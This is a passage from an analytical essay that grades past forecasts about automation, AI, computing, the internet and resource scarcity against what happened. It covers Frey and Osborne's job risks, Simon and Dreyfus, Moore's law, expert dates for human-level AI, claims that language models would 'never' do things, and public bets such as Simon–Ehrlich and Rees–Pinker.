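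The Chicago averages count a tiny occupation as much as a huge one, so small occupations can distort them. Employment of fashion and other models, whom Frey and Osborne gave a 98% chance of automation, rose by 131%. Excluding them lowers the high-risk average from −3% to about −6%, the same as the moderate group's. Prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, grew by 55%, and excluding them lowers the low-risk average from 8% to 5%. The gap between low-risk and high-risk occupations remains after both exclusions.

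The 70 occupations are also an unusual sample. Broady and colleagues started from lists of the jobs with the highest and lowest "AI applicability", which Microsoft researchers had calculated from 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Most ordinary jobs fall between the two extremes, so they are missing. The period also includes the pandemic, which affected some kinds of work much more than others.

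The tests conflict less than they appear to in the table. Two of them compare riskier occupations with safer ones, and in both the riskier ones did worse. Handel compares threatened occupations with the whole economy and finds no general collapse. Frey and Osborne's ratings therefore seem to be of some use in predicting which jobs will do relatively badly, though perhaps no more than the older routine categories. They seem to be of very little use in predicting how many jobs will disappear.

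Official forecasters have also struggled to predict employment in individual occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment in Handel's 27 occupations to grow by 7.8% between 2008 and 2018, which was almost exactly right, but it expected a 3% decline for computer programmers, and the actual decline was 41%. For 2019 to 2029, it projected 20% growth for interpreters and translators, 4% growth for personal financial advisers, and a 14% fall for telemarketers. By 2024, according to Broady and colleagues, employment had fallen by 9% for interpreters and translators, risen by 29% for financial advisers, and fallen by 51% for telemarketers. The two sets of figures are not fully comparable, because Broady and colleagues' data leave out self-employed workers, who include many translators.

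### The 2014 canvass of experts

In *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014), Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Pew had invited people known for their work on the internet or for their earlier predictions, and participation was voluntary, so the split may not represent experts in general.

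The number of employed Americans rose from about 146 million in 2014 to more than 160 million in 2025, and unemployment was lower in 2025 than in 2014. This rules out the more dramatic fears that Pew reported, such as masses of unemployable people and a breakdown of social order. But it does not quite settle Pew's question of whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created, because a growing population also creates jobs and could have raised total employment despite a net loss from AI. Answering that question would require knowing how many jobs there would have been without AI.

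If the answer is no, as seems likely, 52% of the experts were right, about what coin flips would give. Treating the canvass as a 48% forecast of yes gives a Brier score of 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Both figures rest on a single question, so they are weak evidence of the experts' general ability. Pew Research Center also did not ask how confident the experts were. John Markoff, a technology reporter, complained to Pew that he had not been allowed to answer "too hard to predict".

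The experts agreed much more about the technology, and the vast majority expected AI and robotics to be part of many areas of daily life by 2025. They were right at least about software, since ChatGPT alone had reached about a tenth of the world's population by July 2025. But even most of those who were optimistic about employment expected machines to have substantially taken over many existing jobs by 2025, which was too early.

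### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. An article in a leading radiology publication also warned that in a few years "there may be no specialty called radiology".

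Hinton's deadlines were 2021 and 2026, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to medical association figures that Handel cites. In 2025, training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

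Hinton was partly right about the images. Handel notes that in many studies AI already matched or beat radiologists at reading particular kinds of scan. Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was still bad, because reading scans is only part of the job and an ageing population needs more scans. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a country that had followed the advice would have been short of radiologists by the early 2020s.

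### Driverless cars

Car makers made similar promises about driving. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell affordable self-driving cars by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel or pedals for taxi services by 2021, and BMW announced a self-driving model for the same year. None of the three companies kept its promise. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

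Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The prediction "driverless cars by 2020" was therefore correct if it required only that a working system exist somewhere, the standard Kott and Perconti used for weapons, but wrong if it required that ordinary people could buy one. By 2026 Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities, but nearly every car on the road still needed a driver.

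Sceptics had underestimated automation. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complex to program. Six years later, as Frey and Osborne recount, Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Levy and Murnane were thinking of a programmer who writes down every rule, and did not foresee how much a machine could learn from data. Frey and Osborne then overestimated how soon automation would replace truck drivers. Companies only began hauling freight on American highways without a driver in 2025, and on few routes.

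### AI and employment since 2022

The Chicago paper also compares occupations by their exposure to chatbots. Employment rose by 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the 38 most exposed occupations, which include customer service, sales and writing, and fell by about 1% in the 35 least exposed. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped workers in the most exposed occupations more than it replaced them.

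That conclusion is premature. Total American employment rose by about 5% over the same years, so the exposed occupations did no better than average. Most of their growth also came before ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had much time to spread. Their employment peaked in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024, from 8.66 million to 8.62 million, although one small decline is weak evidence of a trend.

Averages for whole occupations can also hide what is happening to new entrants. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from a large American payroll company to separate workers by age. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. One would expect this pattern if companies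 use AI for simple tasks they used to give beginners. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which may explain part of the decline.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT appeared, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Danish employers may have been slower to change whom they hire, and an average over all ages could miss a loss confined to the youngest workers.

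Layoff announcements are a poor guide to whether AI is replacing workers. American employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, only half as many as in the same months of 2025. Broady and colleagues list several companies that were cutting staff while spending more on AI, but a company that dismisses people to pay for data centres has not shown that AI can do their work.

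Programming may be a clearer test. Spotify said in February 2026 that its best developers had not written a line of code since December, because AI now writes it and they check it. Companies will need fewer programmers if they want only a fixed amount of software, but they may need as many as before if cheaper software leads them to order much more of it. Warehouses similarly hired more labourers while robots were spreading.

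## Dated claims about computers and artificial intelligence

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave operations researchers a speech he had written with Allen Newell, his fellow pioneer of artificial intelligence. It was published in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years.

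| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though not in a title match |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new mathematical theorem | A program proved a conjecture from the 1930s in 1996, and AI did more in 2026 |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Critics have never agreed on a date |
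| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or statements about such programs | This has not happened |

None of the four came true by 1967. If Simon was 90% sure of each, his Brier score was 0.81.

The prediction that a computer would discover and prove a new theorem took longest to come true as worded. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought the closest match was a program's proof of the Robbins conjecture, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. But Herbert Robbins had posed the conjecture, so the program had not discovered the theorem. A result from November 2026 fits better. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), describes an AI-generated proof of how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. Many researchers had expected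 a different answer, so the AI discovered the theorem as well as proving it, 59 years after Simon's deadline.

Whether the psychology prediction came true depends partly on what counts as a theory. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon was almost alone in regarding programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories. Psychologists adopted much of the vocabulary of computing, but most of their theories are still neither programs nor statements about programs.

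Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. In an exchange of emails, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. His assessment is defensible for chess and theorems if the dates do not matter, but all four predictions included the words "within ten years".

### "Any work that a man can do"

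Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this claim to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960. The prediction failed under either deadline, 1980 or 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting machines with human-level intelligence, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. Simon named manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. But a comparative advantage means only that a job is worth leaving to people, which can be true even if machines do every job better. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's economic forecast much more than his technical one. His list of jobs that would be hard to automate has held up well, and it resembles the obstacles that Frey and Osborne identified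 half a century later.

A bolder forecast from the same period may not be authentic. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later said the quotation was made up. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also too early, but by decades less than the one in Life.

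The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start designing better machines in 1978, setting off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. His forecast horizon had grown from 16 years to 24. No such machine existed by 2004, the end of his range.

### Dreyfus on chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early critic of such promises. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) describes a pattern of early success, great optimism and then unexpected difficulty. For example, in 1960 a researcher whose program proved simple theorems in geometry wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. That prediction failed. Simon and Newell's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960,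 and Dreyfus could find no improvement since. Two years before Simon's deadline, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

Dreyfus went further and tried to say where the limits were, and he thought they were near. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses. They could handle complex formal problems such as chess only to a small extent, because nobody can search all the possible moves and good players rely on a sense of the whole position. He called activities that depend on context, such as understanding ordinary language, "totally intractable".

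In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Dreyfus lost badly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus then said he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. This is a reasonable defence of the sentence about amateur chess, but not of the claim about a nearby boundary. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary was unreliable. If it wasn't, the boundary left room for machines as good as most human players, and researchers had no reason to give up.

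Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadline. Muehlhauser found his criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons", and thinks Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with those methods. On that reading he did well, because the systems that eventually learned to handle language did so from examples instead of rules written by programmers. But Dreyfus also wrote that significant progress in these areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and language models run on digital chips.

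A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog post about Dreyfus's 1965 paper, calls him a "baseline predictor" who always gives the same answer. Such a predictor, like the no-change forecast, will be right for as long as progress is slow. Dreyfus deserves more credit, because he explained why the methods of the day would fail. But he mistakenly treated a good argument against those methods as an argument against all later ones.

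### The end of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to two years. People have predicted the end of this trend for decades, usually because they thought components could not shrink much further. In 1997 Moore expected it to reach a physical limit in about 2017. In 2012 Michio Kaku, whose earlier book Luu graded at 3%, predicted that it would collapse in about ten years. Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel, said in 2013 that the trend could be called dead in 2020 at the earliest, and possibly in 2022.

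These forecasts are hard to grade because it is no longer obvious what counts as one chip. Nvidia's largest processor had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 208 billion in 2024, doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But the 2024 processor is two chips joined together, each with 104 billion transistors. Counting only one chip gives a doubling about every three years. By that stricter count, the trend has slowed at about the time Moore and Colwell expected, but it has not collapsed. Anyone who planned for a sudden stop would have badly underestimated how much computing power companies could buy in the 2020s.

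### Two forecasts about the internet

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll published an article in Newsweek called "The Internet? Bah!". In its best-known sentence, preserved in Elon University's predictions database, he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and no computer network would change how government works. He was right about CD-ROMs. Although he set no deadlines, his prediction about newspapers has already failed in rich countries, where most readers have given them up for screens.

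Poynter (2015) lists more claims from Stoll's 1995 book. Stoll thought that video on demand would "remain a dream", that his telephone would not merge with his computer, and that the high cost of finding information about people would protect their privacy. He also mocked the idea of buying books over the internet, months before Amazon began selling them. He described the electronic book fairly accurately, as a miniature laptop onto which people would download texts, but he had tried reading such books, found them awful, and seems to have assumed they would stay that way. After two decades online, he knew the technology's faults better than most people, but this did little to help him predict how many of them engineers would fix.

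Robert Metcalfe also knew the technology well, having invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring office computers together. In an InfoWorld column dated 4 December 1995, he predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", as quoted by Elon University. He expected the exponential growth in traffic to overwhelm the network.

America Online, a large access provider, went down for 19 hours in August 1996 and cut off millions of customers, but the internet as a whole kept working. Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he ate all of it with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference, as he reports in *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997). According to South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, he later told a reporter that he had been almost right because he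 had predicted that the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally", which is a much weaker claim than a catastrophic collapse.

The network engineer Scott Bradner (1997) raised a better objection to Metcalfe's prediction of an internet collapse than the fact that it didn't happen. The internet is a collection of separate providers, and Bradner found it hard to imagine all of them failing together, though he allowed that a user who can't load a page does not care where the fault lies. Metcalfe had extrapolated the traffic but not the spending on new capacity that the traffic would pay for.

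### Self-replicating machines

Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, published the most famous technological warning of the period in Wired in April 2000. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn’t need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with Ray Kurzweil. He thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, so one accident or malicious act could spread without limit. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

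Joy thought the breakthrough that would make "assemblers" possible, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, was "quite likely within the next 20 years". A disaster might require this technology, but he gave no date for one. He also expected molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, to mature and become enormously lucrative within the decade. Neither had happened by 2020. Looking back 25 years later, the newsletter Faster, Please! calls nanomachines of the kind Joy imagined a science fiction cliché.

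The prediction about assemblers was not self-defeating, since governments spent heavily on nanotechnology after 2000 and nobody gave up a working assembler. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a reply to Joy, may well be right that technological prophets have tunnel vision because they forget that society shapes a technology as it develops. But that does not explain the failure, because assemblers never got far enough for society to restrain them. The chemist Richard Smalley gave a better explanation in 2001, when he argued that atoms are too sticky, and any mechanical fingers too fat, for such machines to work. The evidence so far favours Smalley. His argument has no bearing on Joy's fears about engineered diseases, which need no assemblers.

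### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to study this history systematically rather than pick a few memorable failures. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

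Forecasters' dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common horizon was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). A date about twenty years away makes the work sound important without the risk of soon being proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

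They concluded that experts were no different from anyone else. This finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's occupation:

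| Group | Date 10–25 years ahead | Date more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most hopeful. This is unsurprising, since someone who thought general AI was a century away would probably have chosen another subject.

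The collection has other weaknesses. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and other unsuitable entries, and added a few predictions, which left 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one man's series of interviews in 2011–12. The people who assembled the data moved in some of the same circles.

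Early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the others have no reason to, so someone collecting predictions will find only the early dates. In a poll from the early 1970s, reported in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, only 17 of 63 specialists expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 26 correctly thought it would take more than fifty. Yet all six of the earliest public predictions in AI Impacts' data put it less than thirty years away, which suggests how large the effect could be.

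Armstrong and Sotala collected predictions with a median date of 2030, so most cannot be checked yet. Their strongest-sounding argument was that 15 predictions that had already failed looked just like the rest. But only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed by 2012, so the failures could not include any with later dates. And if people always predict that an event is twenty years away, those who say so twenty years before it happens will be right.

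### What language models would never do

Sceptical claims about language models, the programs behind modern chatbots, could be checked much sooner. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, complete the words "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". In May 2020, before they presented the paper that July, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after seeing some examples. The failed claim about arithmetic does not settle the argument about meaning, because Bender and Koller could say that a machine may get sums right without understanding them.

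In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. By 2023 GPT-4 could easily answer such questions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024). LeCun had underestimated how much a model can infer about the physical world from text that never states it.

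In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason for thinking such models "doomed". A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of error on each token and cannot recover from a mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. But newer models write out long chains of reasoning, detect errors and go back. A program that checks proofs helps even more, because it can throw away failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time.

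Mathematics has since provided the clearest evidence against the "never" claims. In November 2024 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said the hardest problems in a new AI test, whose answers were known, would resist AI "for several years at least". Eighteen months later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, open since 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

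In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. They argued that more effort makes some kinds of progress predictable, but that an insight can come at any time. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. Armstrong and Sotala had given no date, and their caution looks wiser than the confidence of either side.

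Language was another supposed limit. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that machines will not master human language. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a human and a machine at once for five minutes, then judge which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes of small talk does not show mastery, but they would then need to specify a test that would.

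These examples are well-known failures, so they overstate how often sceptics were wrong. In December 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up fluently, reason unreliably and fall short of general intelligence. Three months later, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the model invented facts and made reasoning errors. Marcus had limited his claim to one forthcoming model. AI researchers as a group could also be too cautious. Those surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) expected AI to outdo people at writing high-school essays by 2026, but teachers were already worrying about essays from ChatGPT by the end of 2022.

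### Early dates for general AI

Enthusiasts made confident errors in the same years. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In the spring of 2025, a few months before that deadline, Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office. Claude lost money, partly because it handed out discounts and sold some items below cost, mistakes that a machine vastly smarter than humans would presumably have avoided.

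In April 2024, Musk set another date, saying that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year or within two years. Those two years ended in April 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, that October, the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The smartest human would do better than that. Musk had not limited his claim to mathematics, where a generous grader could cite the proofs and say he was right.

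Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. AI was producing nearly half of new code at Google by that October, so the 90% forecast failed there. Amodei later said it had come true inside Anthropic. He had not specified whose code he meant, so the forecast's accuracy depends on which companies are counted. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast was too early by perhaps a year for them, and by more for everyone else.

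In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is close but has not passed.

### Late or wrong

Fye and colleagues counted a ten-year prediction as correct if it was off by no more than three years. Simon's chess forecast was off by thirty years and his theorem forecast by 59, so both clearly failed. But computers did eventually do both things, and anyone who concluded in 1968 that they never would was more wrong than Simon. Joy's assemblers and Metcalfe's collapse, by contrast, did not arrive on time or later.

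Sceptics' predictions need dates as much as enthusiasts' do, because a claim that a machine will never do something can be refuted by a single success but never confirmed. If Dreyfus had said in 1965 that no computer would be world chess champion within thirty years, he would have been right by two years.

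## Public bets between optimists and pessimists

When the internet did not collapse as Robert Metcalfe had predicted, he ate his column, but he later said he had been almost right. He had worded the prediction himself, and no opponent had made him define a collapse. Two people who bet against each other have to agree beforehand on what they will measure and when, and the loser pays.

The stakes can also show how confident each side is. Someone who risks $a to win $b can expect to profit only if the chance of winning is above a/(a + b). With equal stakes that threshold is 50%, so someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure can take the same side. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, staked $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus that AI would manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to write a book good enough for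 a Pulitzer Prize. The bet made sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91%. Marcus needed only to think it was below that, so his acceptance shows much less about his confidence.

Even bettors who try to agree on terms can leave one undefined. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* records the blogger's 2017 bet of $100 with Brundage that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two of them, but perhaps only because it could issue commands faster than a human. The bettors had assumed a fair match without defining it, and the blogger lists the result as unclear.

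Losers often point out that a single bet also yields only one outcome. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from the atmospheric scientist Hugh Ellsaesser because 1990 was the warmest year on record by all three measures they had chosen. "I think he lucked out," Ellsaesser said, according to the environmental writer Donella Meadows. People also choose which bets to offer and accept, so the bets they make are not a random sample of their opinions.

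### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

Paul Ehrlich said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon offered him a more practical bet. Simon thought that when a material became expensive, people would use less, recycle, look for new supplies and invent substitutes until it was cheaper than before. He challenged anyone who disagreed to choose some raw materials and a date more than a year away, and offered to bet that their prices would not rise faster than inflation.

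Ehrlich, who expected population growth to deplete resources and drive prices up steeply, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and both sides signed a contract in October 1980. If the $1,000 basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's group would. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the basket's value, because prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

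All five metals became cheaper in real terms. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by around 20%, while nickel and chromium fell only slightly. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* puts the real fall in the basket's price at 36%, which is enough to explain the large cheque if the debt was in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so a $1,000 basket that kept pace with inflation would have ended up costing about $1,580, and 36% of that is roughly $570.

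Simon could easily have won nothing, because the contract was void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were in Saudi Arabia by then, but the war with Iraq did not begin until the following January.

### The same bet in other decades

In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) recalculated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 to find out whether Simon was lucky. Ehrlich would have won most of them. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods, and the decade ending in 2008 was his best.

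HumanProgress, a project of the free-market Cato Institute, got the opposite result by measuring prices by how long a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals, and by leaving out years when the United States was at war. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately in each calendar decade and found a fairly even split.

| Analysis | Bets replayed | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
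| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods | Price after inflation | Ehrlich, 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 twenty-five-year periods | Price after inflation | Ehrlich, 59.5% |
| HumanProgress | 110 ten-year periods | Hours of work | Simon, 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | 73 ten-year periods, without war years | Hours of work | Simon, 69.9% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal, each decade | Price after inflation | About even |

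None of this shows that either man had a reliable advantage. A bet that starts in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1981, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades. Ten coin tosses produce six or more heads 38% of the time. Both of HumanProgress's changes also help Simon. Wages have grown faster than consumer prices over the long run, so most things look cheaper in hours of work, and counting the War on Terror as a war probably removes much of the metals boom of the 2000s.

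Simon let his opponents choose the metals, so he did not win by picking favourable ones. *Better lucky than good*, a financial analysis, finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully. Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered, but that hardly excuses Ehrlich's forecast that growing scarcity would push prices up steeply. If prices are about as likely to fall as to rise, that forecast was wrong whichever decade one picks.

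Simon's original challenge was about the long run, and long-run prices also favour him. Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much as they did in 1900, although the world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* (Lawn, 2010) objects that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to each other, not how much is left. That is a reason for caution about the distant future, but Ehrlich had accepted prices as the test.

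Another failed prediction of scarcity was about oil. According to Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets*, the energy banker Matthew Simmons bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 in 2005 that oil would average $200 a barrel in 2010. It averaged about $80.

### The rematch Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets on trends between 1994 and 2004, including more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Simon refused. He said it was as if he had predicted better Olympic performances and they had offered to bet on the condition of the track.

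Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, calculated that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With later data the score becomes nine to three, partly because AIDS deaths rose and then fell sharply. Simon had said he would rather bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. He would have won on all of those except skin cancer.

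Each side could draw up a list it would win because the two sides disagreed less about the trends than about which ones mattered. Some of Ehrlich and Schneider's bets were also close to certain. Cropland per person, for example, was bound to shrink as the population grew, which Simon could also have expected. Bryan Caplan argues in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It, that a bet is informative only because both sides agree to the measure in advance.

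Ehrlich died in March 2026. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a friend of thirty years recalls that Ehrlich eventually admitted he had not understood how well markets could bring down commodity prices. The friend still thinks Ehrlich was right on the larger question, because clean air and a stable climate have no market price to prompt people to protect them. This is a good reason not to treat Simon's win as evidence about climate change, but Ehrlich's forecast about metals was still wrong.

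### Rees, Pinker and the origin of Covid-19

Martin Rees predicted on Long Bets, a public register of wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He used "bioerror" to mean an accident with effects like those of an attack, so his prediction was broader than the forecasts of biological attack in Lugar's survey.

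Rees thought that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause such a disaster. In 2017 Steven Pinker bet against him, with $400 at stake for charity. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction and that even fewer of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a deadly germ. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose the bet.

Covid-19 easily passed the threshold of a million casualties in the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. Rees would therefore win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker would win if it had jumped from animals. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence (Rees 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*).

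In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule for their bet. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The American, European and Canadian agencies had not taken a position. The list also included China's agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave the condition a 1% chance. The question the bettors had adopted, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

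The rule tested whether health agencies would speak up, which has little to do with where the virus came from. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6. By that estimate, Rees's prediction was probably right, even though he lost the bet. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) wrote that he and Rees had not foreseen such an ambiguous chain of events, and that winning did not settle the scientific question.

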